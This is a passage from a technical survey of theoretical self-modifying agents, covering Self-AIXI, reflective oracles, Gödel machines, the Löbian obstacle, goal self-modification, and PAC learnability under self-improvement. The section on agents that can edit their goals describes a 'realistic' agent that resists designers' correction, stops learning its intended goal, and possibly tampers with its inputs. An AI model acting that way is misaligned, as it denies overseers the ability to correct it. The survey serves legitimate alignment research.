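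Players who don't know the game may, like AIXI, never try the actions they would need to take to learn about it. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling to make the players explore. They prove that some limit-computable strategies of this kind converge to best responses in every computable game, meaning that for any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response goes to 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had already obtained convergence with Thompson sampling in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues write that this work did not correctly formulate or solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

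### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures. Some successful learning systems, such as DeepMind's MuZero, instead train a policy to predict the actions that a limited search would choose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a similar but idealised agent called Self-AIXI. It has one Bayesian mixture over environments and a second, ζ, over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. In each round, it calculates the expected reward of every action, assuming that ζ will choose all later ones, and takes the action with the highest value.

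Because ζ learns from these choices, it can come to predict the improved behaviour, which gives the agent a better policy to improve on in later rounds. Under certain assumptions, the agent's expected reward approaches AIXI's. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

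The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ, but Catt and colleagues don't construct such a class. Adding a mixture to its own list of hypotheses doesn't change the mixture, because averaging a mixture with itself gives the same mixture. But adding Self-AIXI's policy to the list for ζ can change ζ, and the agent may then choose a different policy from the one added. This is the same loop as in matching pennies, but with one player instead of two. Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently show how to remove the loop with reflective oracles.

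Another assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Let the gap be the difference between the best possible expected reward and the reward the agent would expect if ζ chose its actions. The assumption requires that even the worst action leads to an expected gap at most 1 + α times as large as the agent's usual behaviour does, where γ(1 + α) is below 1 and γ is the discount factor. If the best single action improves on ζ by less than β on average, the expected gap is then less than

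β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this is about 0.18.

Wyeth gives an example in which this assumption can fail. An agent wants to move to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it could also choose to sink once in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If ζ gives a 40% chance that the agent will swim after jumping in, jumping is worth only 0.4, so the agent stays and never learns that it would have swum. An agent that plans two steps ahead would jump, because its plan includes the decision to swim.

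Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this for agents that use Solomonoff's weights. For any fixed number of planning steps, one can choose a universal machine and a computable environment so that the agent never converges to a best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. The proof builds on the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter. If the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes, convergence no longer depends on the assumption.

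Planning far ahead also has a disadvantage, because it assumes that the agent will carry out its plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, since it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. An agent that plans one step ahead and predicts its later actions could learn to avoid the rooms.

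Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing actions in the same way. The post now marks the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. Wyeth no longer thinks the theorem is true as stated.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them. Each hypothesis, called a universe, is a probability distribution over histories of actions and percepts that describes both the agent and its environment, including other agents. The mixture over universes, ρ, predicts the agent's next action as well as the next percept, and its weights change after each action and each percept.

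The difference matters when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose the agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given above, and gives equal weight to two universes, one in which both copies cooperate and one in which both defect. Cooperating would rule out the second universe and lead to 3 points, while defecting would lead to 1, so the agent cooperates. If its beliefs about itself and its opponent were separate, it would expect the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever the agent did. It would then defect, because its expected payoff would be 2.5 points from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating.

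Treating its own actions as evidence can also mislead an agent. The imitating model, for example, opens a box at random and then assigns probability 1 to the prize being inside. The inference is valid only if the agent's choice and the state of the world have a common cause.

Solomonoff's weights always favour some universes in which agents resemble each other. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and an environment containing a copy of it takes 1,200, a program for the two together may need only about 1,200 bits instead of 2,200, because it can use the same code twice. Wyeth finds, however, that joint and separate beliefs based on reflective oracles give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Their total logarithmic losses therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence. That difference may still change what the agent does in a game it plays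 only once.

If ρ dominates the actual universe, ρ's forecasts of actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities by merging of opinions. The actual universe contains an agent that uses ρ, so the class must include universes that contain such agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* meets this requirement with the Reflective Universal Inductor.

1. Take all programs that print bits and may query an oracle. Before printing each bit, a program must first compute, without using the oracle, the maximum number of queries it will make for that bit.
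2. Define ρ as the mixture of these programs' output distributions, with positive prior weights such as 2^(−K).
3. Require the oracle to answer queries about ρ itself. After a string h, it answers yes if ρ gives the next bit b a probability above p and no if the probability is below p, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

The definition is circular, because ρ depends on programs whose output depends on the oracle's answers about ρ. The paper proves that, for any positive weights a program can approximate from below, some oracle satisfies the definition. It is not known whether that oracle is unique. Since ρ is a mixture over all these programs, it dominates each of them, and its forecasts converge in every universe that one of them describes.

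This approach and the one based on reflective oracles have different advantages.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the queries | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The forecasts of ρ |
| Programs that run forever | The oracle may assign their missing probability to 0 or 1 | Their missing probability doesn't count |
| Prior weights | Agents may have different weights | All agents share the same weights |
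| Number of queries | Unlimited | Limited before each bit |
| Planning | Over an infinite future | A finite number of steps, with a small error |

The Reflective Universal Inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original predictor because programs that produce no output don't affect its forecasts. The limit on queries rules out exact planning over an infinite future, but an agent can increase the number of steps and reduce the error over time. Groups of such agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs.

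### Limits of both constructions

An agent's best response to its own beliefs may still be a poor policy, as with AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. Learning from its own actions can make this problem worse for an agent, because it may take a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

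Both constructions also require all agents to use the same oracle. If one agent's oracle always answers yes to the self-confirming query described above and another's always answers no, the two agents will make different forecasts about the same program. A shared oracle amounts to an agreement computed in advance. It is an open question how separate agents could reach such an agreement by themselves.

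Neither construction limits the agents' computation. A neural network that approximated ρ would probably lack a grain of truth, and the theorems don't show how much accuracy it would lose. Unlimited computation also removes one of the main reasons for an agent to improve its own code, since a faster algorithm wouldn't help it. Wyeth and Hutter therefore find it unclear how AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat recursive self-improvement. They also discuss a 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. To Wyeth and Hutter, this proposal seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but it makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory.

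A hypothesized universe can include events that change the agent's actions, such as radiation damage, and ρ can learn to predict their effects. But the convergence theorem covers only ρ's forecasts, so it helps the agent only while the agent uses them. It gives the agent no way to judge beforehand whether a new prediction rule would be better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists as an open problem how an agent could safely change its own decision algorithm or goals while staying aligned with its earlier version's goals.

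## Self-rewriting justified by proof

An agent that can edit its own code needs some way to judge a new version before switching to it. One proposal is to require a proof that the switch is worthwhile. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005) describes an agent of this kind, the Gödel machine, and proves that its rewrites are optimal in a certain sense. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it hard for such an agent to approve a successor that reasons the way it does.

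### The Gödel machine

The machine runs on a computer for a single lifetime of limited length. Its goal is to maximize a utility function u, such as the expected total reward over the rest of that lifetime. Its initial code has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a change to the code would be useful. The machine may rewrite either part.

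The designer writes the axioms for these proofs into the initial code. They cover:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory;
- the rewards and costs of inputs, outputs and computing steps;
- what the designer knows about the environment, for example that it follows some unknown computable probability distribution;
- the initial code itself;
- the utility function;
- standard arithmetic, probability theory and statistics.

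The code can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

A rewrite happens in three steps.

1. The searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes out a candidate rewrite and a proof. They can extend the proof only with an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines or a fact read directly from the machine's memory.
2. A checking routine tests whether the proof ends in a target theorem, which has the form

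   u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(keep searching at time t₁).

3. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all of the old code.

The proof only has to show which utility is higher. In Schmidhuber's example, a candidate rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the speedup outweighs the small overhead of the change, even if neither utility is known exactly.

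The initial searcher gives each small program w a probability P(w). In phase i, it runs every program with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. A program with probability 2⁻²⁰ that needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes within about 4 billion steps of search. AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI, has a fixed proof searcher that first examines every proof up to a chosen length L, which takes time of order L · 2^L. A Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a faster one if it proved the change worthwhile.

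### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber proved that whenever the machine rewrites itself because of a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it applies to any utility function the formal language can express.

The proof compares the machine's two options, switching now and continuing to search. The utility of searching already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find later. If waiting for one of these were better, the target theorem would be false, so the machine would not have proved it.

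For example, suppose that 100 hours remain and the current code earns 1 unit of reward per hour. After 10 more hours, the searcher would find a rewrite B that earns 3 per hour, so waiting for B earns 10 + 270 = 280. Switching now to a rewrite A that earns 2 per hour but deletes the searcher earns only 200, so the target theorem for A is false. If A keeps the searcher and still finds B after 10 hours, switching to A earns 20 + 270 = 290, and the machine should switch.

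Most of the Global Optimality Theorem's content comes from the definition of the target theorem. The machine switches only after proving that switching is better than waiting, and the optimality theorem concludes that it was. "Globally optimal" doesn't mean that the machine has found the best possible program. A rewrite that would earn 5 per hour has no effect on the comparison if the searcher would need 200 hours to prove it useful.

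### Premises of the theorem

The last step of the proof requires the axioms to be true, at least in what they imply about the two utilities. Consistency isn't enough, because consistent axioms can be false and lead to false target theorems. The designer must also supply the utility function, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that choice is good.

The third premise is that useful rewrites have proofs that the machine can find in time. Without them, the machine never changes its initial code, however bad that code is. The theorem still holds in this case, because it concerns only the rewrites that the machine makes. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber accepts that some environments and utility functions prevent the machine from ever proving a target theorem. He argues that this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But programmers regularly improve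 software by testing changes, without proving that they are useful.

For prediction, the axioms about the environment serve as a hypothesis class. Suppose they describe the data as independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, but the actual sequence is 010101…. The machine might prove that deleting all code that looks for patterns would save time without making its forecasts worse. After the rewrite it would forecast about 0.5 forever and never learn the pattern, even though the rewrite is optimal relative to the axioms.

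### The Löbian obstacle

Even with true axioms, a machine may be unable to prove that an obviously safe rewrite is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares study it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), using a simpler agent than the Gödel machine. The agent departs from its default action only if a formal theory T, such as standard set theory, proves that another action has at least as much expected utility.

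Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′. The agent doesn't yet know what the successor will observe or prove, so it argues in general terms.

1. The successor will either take its own default action or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T′ proves about these actions is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default action would.
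4. The successor's default action is at least as good as the agent's current one.
5. So creating the successor is at least as good as the agent's default action.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code and step 4 by using its model of the environment. For step 2, T must prove □φ → φ for every relevant sentence φ, where □φ means that T′ proves φ.

If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies. The theorem covers any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

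1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Add "not φ" to T as an axiom.
2. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ.
3. T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "not φ" causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

T can therefore prove step 2 only for sentences that it already proves. Let φ be the sentence "this action is at least as good as the default". If T proved step 2 for every action, it would prove that every action, including the worst, is at least as good as the default. If T proved step 2 for "0 = 1", it would be inconsistent. A consistent agent therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same theory, even an exact copy of itself. It could still check any particular proof that the successor showed it.

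Fallenstein and Soares find a related problem for Gödel machines. To prove a target theorem, the machine has to show that continuing to search would be worse than switching. But it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, every target theorem would be provable, and its proof searcher might happen to "prove" and adopt the best possible rewrite. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that switching now is strictly better.

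Adding step 2 to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent, and it could lead to very bad decisions. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that someone will still press it if the successor waits too. The agent takes whatever its successor proves to be true, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory can't complete the argument, so it presses the button. A solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore allow safe rewrites without allowing endless delay.

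### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and form Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

Fallenstein showed in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of true theories in which each theory proves that the next one is correct about statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a program can check each ψ(ℓ). In a computable environment, ψ(ℓ) can be "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". The agent can then rewrite itself any number of times, but it can't in general trust the next theory's proofs of statements of other forms, such as "someone will press the button at some time".

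Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can also have this form if the agent discounts later rewards. At any time, the reward a plan has earned so far is a lower limit on its total. Adding the most discounted reward it could still earn gives an upper limit. Plan A is at least as good as plan B exactly when no upper limit for A is below a lower limit for B.

Another method, parametric polymorphism, lets every successor use the same theory. The theory includes a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and axioms of the form

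if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Before acting, the agent must prove that it will cause no disaster in the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is larger, the successor's proof of safety for κ steps lets the agent conclude that the κ − 1 steps after its own will be safe, which makes κ steps including its own. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ, so the agents can go on approving successors forever. However, the method doesn't work for goals without a deadline. If the successor proves that someone will press the button at some time, the agent can conclude this only if κ is greater than 0, which it can't prove.

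An agent can also base its trust in a successor on a model, which is a mathematical structure in which all of a theory's axioms, and therefore all of its theorems, are true. If the agent can construct a model of its successor's theory, it can trust the successor's theorems, as long as they mean the same inside the model as outside it. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers work by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that applies this idea, under the name model polymorphism, to a logic used in computer theorem provers. The method requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist.

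Other proposals restrict what the successor may do or change the rules of reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which could mean that a self-modifying machine may not rewrite some of its code. Schmidhuber's approach depends on the machine being free to rewrite all of it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle. Löb's theorem follows if agents believe all theorems, accept the consequences of their beliefs and believe that they hold those beliefs. To avoid the obstacle, a logic has to restrict at least one of these principles or the agent's trust in its own beliefs.

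### Expected utility instead of proof

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need to prove that its successor is always right. A logical inductor, for example, trusts its own later prices without such a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They look for conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser would not choose to modify itself.

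Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, and assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore just as good. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its actions in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. In practice, an agent usually can't predict what a more capable successor will do and has to judge it by more general properties.

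The second theorem covers an agent that chooses each action separately. Such an agent can have a reason to modify itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice and doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability 0.9, it expects $4.50 from pressing red and only $1 from pressing green, so it presses red and misses the $10. The theorem assumes that such coordination failures don't occur. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and begin to replace it with more detailed ones.

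In both theorems, the agent calculates expected utility from its own probabilities. An agent with poor forecasts may therefore expect no more gain from changing its design than an agent with good forecasts does.

Some researchers nevertheless prefer this approach to formal proof. In a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, one writer says they lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions they need look less suspicious. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective research trainees, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress.

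### Agents that can edit their goals

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent will want to preserve its goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent wants this depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's model, each action can also choose the agent's next policy or utility function. The paper compares three value functions, using uₜ for the current utility function and γ for the discount factor.

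- A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of uₜ₊₁ + γV(π). It judges each outcome by the goal it will have afterwards.
- An ignorant agent maximises the expected value of uₜ + γV(π). It uses its current goal but assumes that its current policy π will choose all later actions.
- A realistic agent maximises the expected value of uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁). It uses its current goal and takes into account that the modified policy πₜ₊₁ will choose the next action.

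Their example is a chess program that discovers a command for changing its own utility function to a constant 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program expects an average reward of 0.5 per round if it keeps its goal. If it edits the goal, it will play carelessly and average 0.1. The value functions then give the following totals.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of editing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
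| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Edits the goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove these results in general. For a hedonistic agent, changing its utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal, since no policy can have a higher value. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it ignores how a modification affects its later actions. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goal. Otherwise, some later policy would do worse after a percept that the agent considers possible. Then keeping the original policy would have had a higher expected value, so the agent wouldn't have made the change.

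An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, but only in situations that the agent's own actions can lead to. It also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, for example by using a delusion box.

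A realistic agent can preserve things its designers would want to change. If its original goal is wrong, the agent will resist correction. If its designers intend it to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove an exploration rule such as Thompson sampling, because exploration usually lowers expected utility under the agent's current beliefs.

The model lets an agent change its policy or goal but not its beliefs. A realistic agent therefore judges every new policy by its existing forecasts. If these are wrong, the agent may reject a successor that would act differently because its forecasts are better. The theorem shows that the agent will keep its goal, but not that it will improve its predictor.

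### Rewrites chosen by tests

Several recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program and keeps a growing collection of versions. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues find that a version's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, so they judge a version by its descendants' results. An agent that relies on tests can adopt useful changes that no one can prove useful, but a high score on past tasks doesn't guarantee success on new ones, especially if the agent can keep enlarging the set of programs it chooses from.

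## Keeping a prediction guarantee while the learner changes

An agent that rewrites itself, whether it relies on proofs or on tests, may replace its prediction rule. A short extension of the proof of the ln(1/w) bound for Bayesian mixtures covers this case if each new predictor keeps enough of the old one. The extension assumes passive prediction and a machine that keeps running whatever code the learner has chosen.

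### What each rewrite costs

Suppose a learner starts with the predictor ρ₀, replaces it with ρ₁, then with ρ₂, and so on. Let h be the history at the time of rewrite i, and suppose that for every possible continuation y,

ρᵢ(y | h) ≥ cᵢ · ρᵢ₋₁(y | h),

where cᵢ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The learner as a whole is also a predictor, R, which forecasts with ρ₀ until the first rewrite, with ρ₁ until the second, and so on. A bound for R after k rewrites takes three steps.

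1. After rewrite k, R gives the remaining symbols at least cₖ times the probability that ρₖ₋₁ would have given them. Undoing this rewrite would therefore raise the probability of the whole string x by a factor of at most 1/cₖ.
2. Undoing the other rewrites in the same way, from the last to the first, gives R(x) ≥ c₁c₂…cₖ · ρ₀(x).
3. If ρ₀ is a mixture that gives the source μ the prior weight w, then ρ₀(x) ≥ wμ(x). The rest of the proof for a fixed mixture applies unchanged, so

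Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w) + ln(1/c₁) + … + ln(1/cₖ).

The learner can look at the data before choosing when to make a rewrite and what to change, because the inequality in step 2 holds for each string separately.

Ten rewrites with c = 1/2 add 6.93 nats, as much as dividing the source's prior weight by 1,024. If the source has weight 1/1024 and the informed predictor loses 1,000, these rewrites raise the bound on excess loss in decisions from about 174 to about 250. If the rewrites never stop, the result depends on how fast the constants approach 1. The last column gives the penalty for the low starting weight of a new hypothesis that receives the share 1 − c at the thousandth rewrite.

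| Constant for rewrite i | Added after 10 rewrites | After 1,000 | Without end | Starting cost for the 1,000th newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.93 | 693 | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 1 − 1/(i + 1) | 2.40 | 6.91 | Infinite | 6.91 |
| 1 − 1/(i + 1)² | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 13.8 |

In the last row, the product of the constants after k rewrites is (k + 2)/(2(k + 1)), which approaches 1/2, so even endless rewrites add only ln 2 in total. The drawback is that predictors added late start with tiny weights and need more evidence before they influence the forecast.

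If the sum is infinite, the learner can keep making errors. Suppose that the source prints only zeros and the learner starts with a perfect predictor. At every rewrite, the learner gives half of the weight to a new hypothesis that the next symbol is a 1. The next zero eliminates that hypothesis and restores the old forecast, but the following rewrite repeats the mistake. Each rewrite adds ln 2 to the sum, and the forecasts never converge.

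The constant must hold for whole continuations, which is much stricter than limiting the change in the next forecast. Suppose a faster version of a predictor gives every symbol at least 99.9% of the probability that the original gave it. Over a million rounds, the guaranteed fraction falls to 0.999^1,000,000, so the faster version's total log loss can be about 1,000 nats higher.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to make the new predictor a mixture, with weight c on the old predictor and 1 − c on the new method. The learner then has to keep running the old predictor, which is inconvenient if the rewrite was meant to save time.

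Keeping the old predictor is sufficient to preserve the guarantee, but not always necessary. For a learner that uses mixtures throughout, the bound depends only on how a rewrite changes the current weight of the true source. Cutting a list of 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses to 32 that include the source multiplies its weight by 32 and lowers the bound by 3.5 nats. If the source is among the 992 deleted hypotheses, the learner has no guarantee. The learner has no way to distinguish these cases unless it is given the source.

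### Lists of experts that grow

The rewrite bound follows easily from dominance, and research on expert advice contains similar results. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) covers the case where new experts can arrive in any round. Under logarithmic loss, its algorithm GrowingHedge works like a Bayesian mixture, except in how it weights new experts. If the learner's total loss is L when expert i arrives, the expert starts with weight πᵢe^(−L), where πᵢ is a positive number that the learner chooses at that moment. This is the weight the expert would have if it had started with weight πᵢ in the first round and made the same forecasts as the learner since then.

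From the arrival of expert i onwards, the learner's regret to it is at most

ln( (π₁ + … + π_M) / πᵢ ),

where M is the number of experts that have arrived so far. For logarithmic loss the proof is short. Each round multiplies the total weight by e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the learner's loss in that round, and newcomers add their own πe^(−L). The total weight after any round is therefore (π₁ + … + π_M)e^(−L), with L now the learner's loss up to that round. Expert i's weight can't exceed this total, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

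If every πᵢ is 1, the regret to any of 1,024 experts is at most 6.93 nats, the same bound as if all had been present from the start. Adding one expert to N existing ones multiplies each existing expert's share by N/(N + 1). This factor is the constant c in the rewrite bound and produces the middle row of the table.

The learner can also give more weight to experts that arrive early. Suppose one expert arrives in every round and the expert from round t gets weight π = 1/t. Over a million rounds, the bound for the expert that arrived in round 100 is 7.3 nats, compared with 13.8 under equal weights. The learner can run without advance knowledge of how many experts will arrive or how long the game will last.

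A learner may also want to return to an expert it had stopped trusting. Mourtada and Maillard handle this with a prior over sequences of experts, following the Fixed Share algorithm that Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998. The regret to any such sequence is at most the sum of ln(1/θ) over all rounds, where θ is the prior probability of what the sequence does in that round, either staying with the current expert or switching to the next one. With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, there are 1,024^10,000 possible sequences, but their algorithm needs only one weight per expert. If the best sequence switches three times between experts already on the list, the regret is at most about 65 nats.

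### Hypotheses invented after seeing the data

GrowingHedge gives a new expert no credit for fitting old data, but philosophers have examined what happens when a new hypothesis does get that credit. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, start from a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn for Bayesians who add hypotheses during an inquiry. In one version, the agent reserves some prior weight for a "catch-all" that covers all hypotheses not yet formulated. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it prior weight from this reserve and then updates on all the past data as usual.

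Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that none of the proposed versions guarantees that such an agent still converges to the truth once the true hypothesis is on its list, because false hypotheses that overfit the data may keep arriving forever.

For example, suppose the source is a fair coin and the fair-coin hypothesis is on the list. After 100 tosses, someone adds the hypothesis that the sequence consists of exactly those 100 results followed by endless heads. This hypothesis gives the past data probability 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior weight of only 10⁻²⁰ and the fair coin has nearly 1, the fair coin's posterior weight falls below one ten-billionth. The next tail refutes the new hypothesis, but someone can then add another of the same kind. In the rewrite bound, each of these additions has a constant c close to zero.

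The proposed remedy, a "forward-looking" Bayesian agent, treats each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability as the agent did, so the hypothesis starts with a weight equal to its prior weight. The prior weights of all new hypotheses must add up to no more than the reserve. Under these two rules, the agent's forecasts of the next symbols converge with probability 1 after the true hypothesis is added.

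GrowingHedge treats newcomers the same way and has the same disadvantage. A good theory gets no credit for explaining old observations, even if its inventor never looked at them. But a good newcomer usually gains weight quickly. If it starts with weight 1/10,000 and predicts every bit correctly while the other hypotheses all forecast 0.5, the newcomer holds more than half of the weight after 14 bits. Sterkenburg and de Heide don't address where new hypotheses come from or when an agent should look for them.

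### Learning from independent examples

Statistical learning theory gives a different answer to the question of how far a learner may change. It assumes that each example, an input paired with a label, is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The learner sees m examples and chooses a function to predict the labels of new inputs from the same distribution.

A class of functions is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if there is a learner that, for any ε and δ above zero and given enough examples, has error at most ε above that of the best function in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed can depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution the examples come from.

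Whether this is possible depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "label 1 if x is at least k" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single input either label but can't assign 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. Rules that label inputs by the sign of a polynomial of degree d in one variable have VC dimension d + 1.

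Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when PAC learnability survives self-modification. They distinguish five kinds of change:

- Algorithmic changes affect the update rule, the step sizes or the decision when to stop training.
- Representational changes affect the class of functions, for example by adding features.
- Architectural changes affect the wiring, depth or memory access of a network.
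- Substrate changes affect the machine that runs the learner.
- Metacognitive changes affect the rule that selects and approves the other changes.

The agent makes a change if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. This test is simpler than the Gödel machine's, which compares switching with further search. The reachable family contains every function class the agent could come to use by following this rule from its starting state. By the revised main theorem, learnability is preserved exactly when the union of these classes has finite VC dimension.

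The proof has two halves.

1. Suppose the union has VC dimension K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every function in the union is then within a constant times √((K + ln(1/δ))/m) of its true error. Because this holds for all the functions at once, it doesn't matter which changes the agent makes or how it uses the training data to choose them.
2. Suppose the VC dimension is infinite. For any m, the union can then label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way. Choose the labels at random and let each of these inputs be equally likely. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the inputs, and it can only guess the labels of the others. Its expected error is at least 1/4, although some function in the union makes no errors. No m is therefore large enough for every distribution.

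The 2025 version of the theorem limited the VC dimension of each reachable class separately. The revision makes clear that this isn't enough by itself. Suppose an agent repeatedly replaces its class with one that contains a single function, which memorises the training data and labels everything else 0. Each class has VC dimension 0, but together the classes can produce every labelling of any finite set of inputs.

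An agent that raises the degree of its polynomial can lose learnability while its utility goes up. With 150 different inputs, a polynomial of degree 149 can fit any labels, including random ones. If the agent's utility rises with its fit to the training data, the agent can prove that many of the steps towards degree 149 are improvements. If nothing limits the degree, the family of polynomials it can reach has infinite VC dimension.

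Most other changes to the learner reduce to the same condition. A new architecture affects the guarantee only by changing which functions the learner can represent, and if their VC dimension is infinite, no training algorithm can restore the guarantee. Moving the learner between general-purpose computers changes its running time but not the number of examples it needs. Moving it to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can make even the simple rule "label 1 if x is at least k" unlearnable. For example, a learner with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, so it can distinguish at most 1,024 values of k.

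### A rule with two gates

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if it passes two tests. First, the new class of functions must lie within a family that has VC dimension at most K and was fixed before the agent saw the validation data. Second, the change must reduce validation error by at least 2ε + τ, where ε bounds the gap between validation error and true error for every function in the family, and τ is a safety margin.

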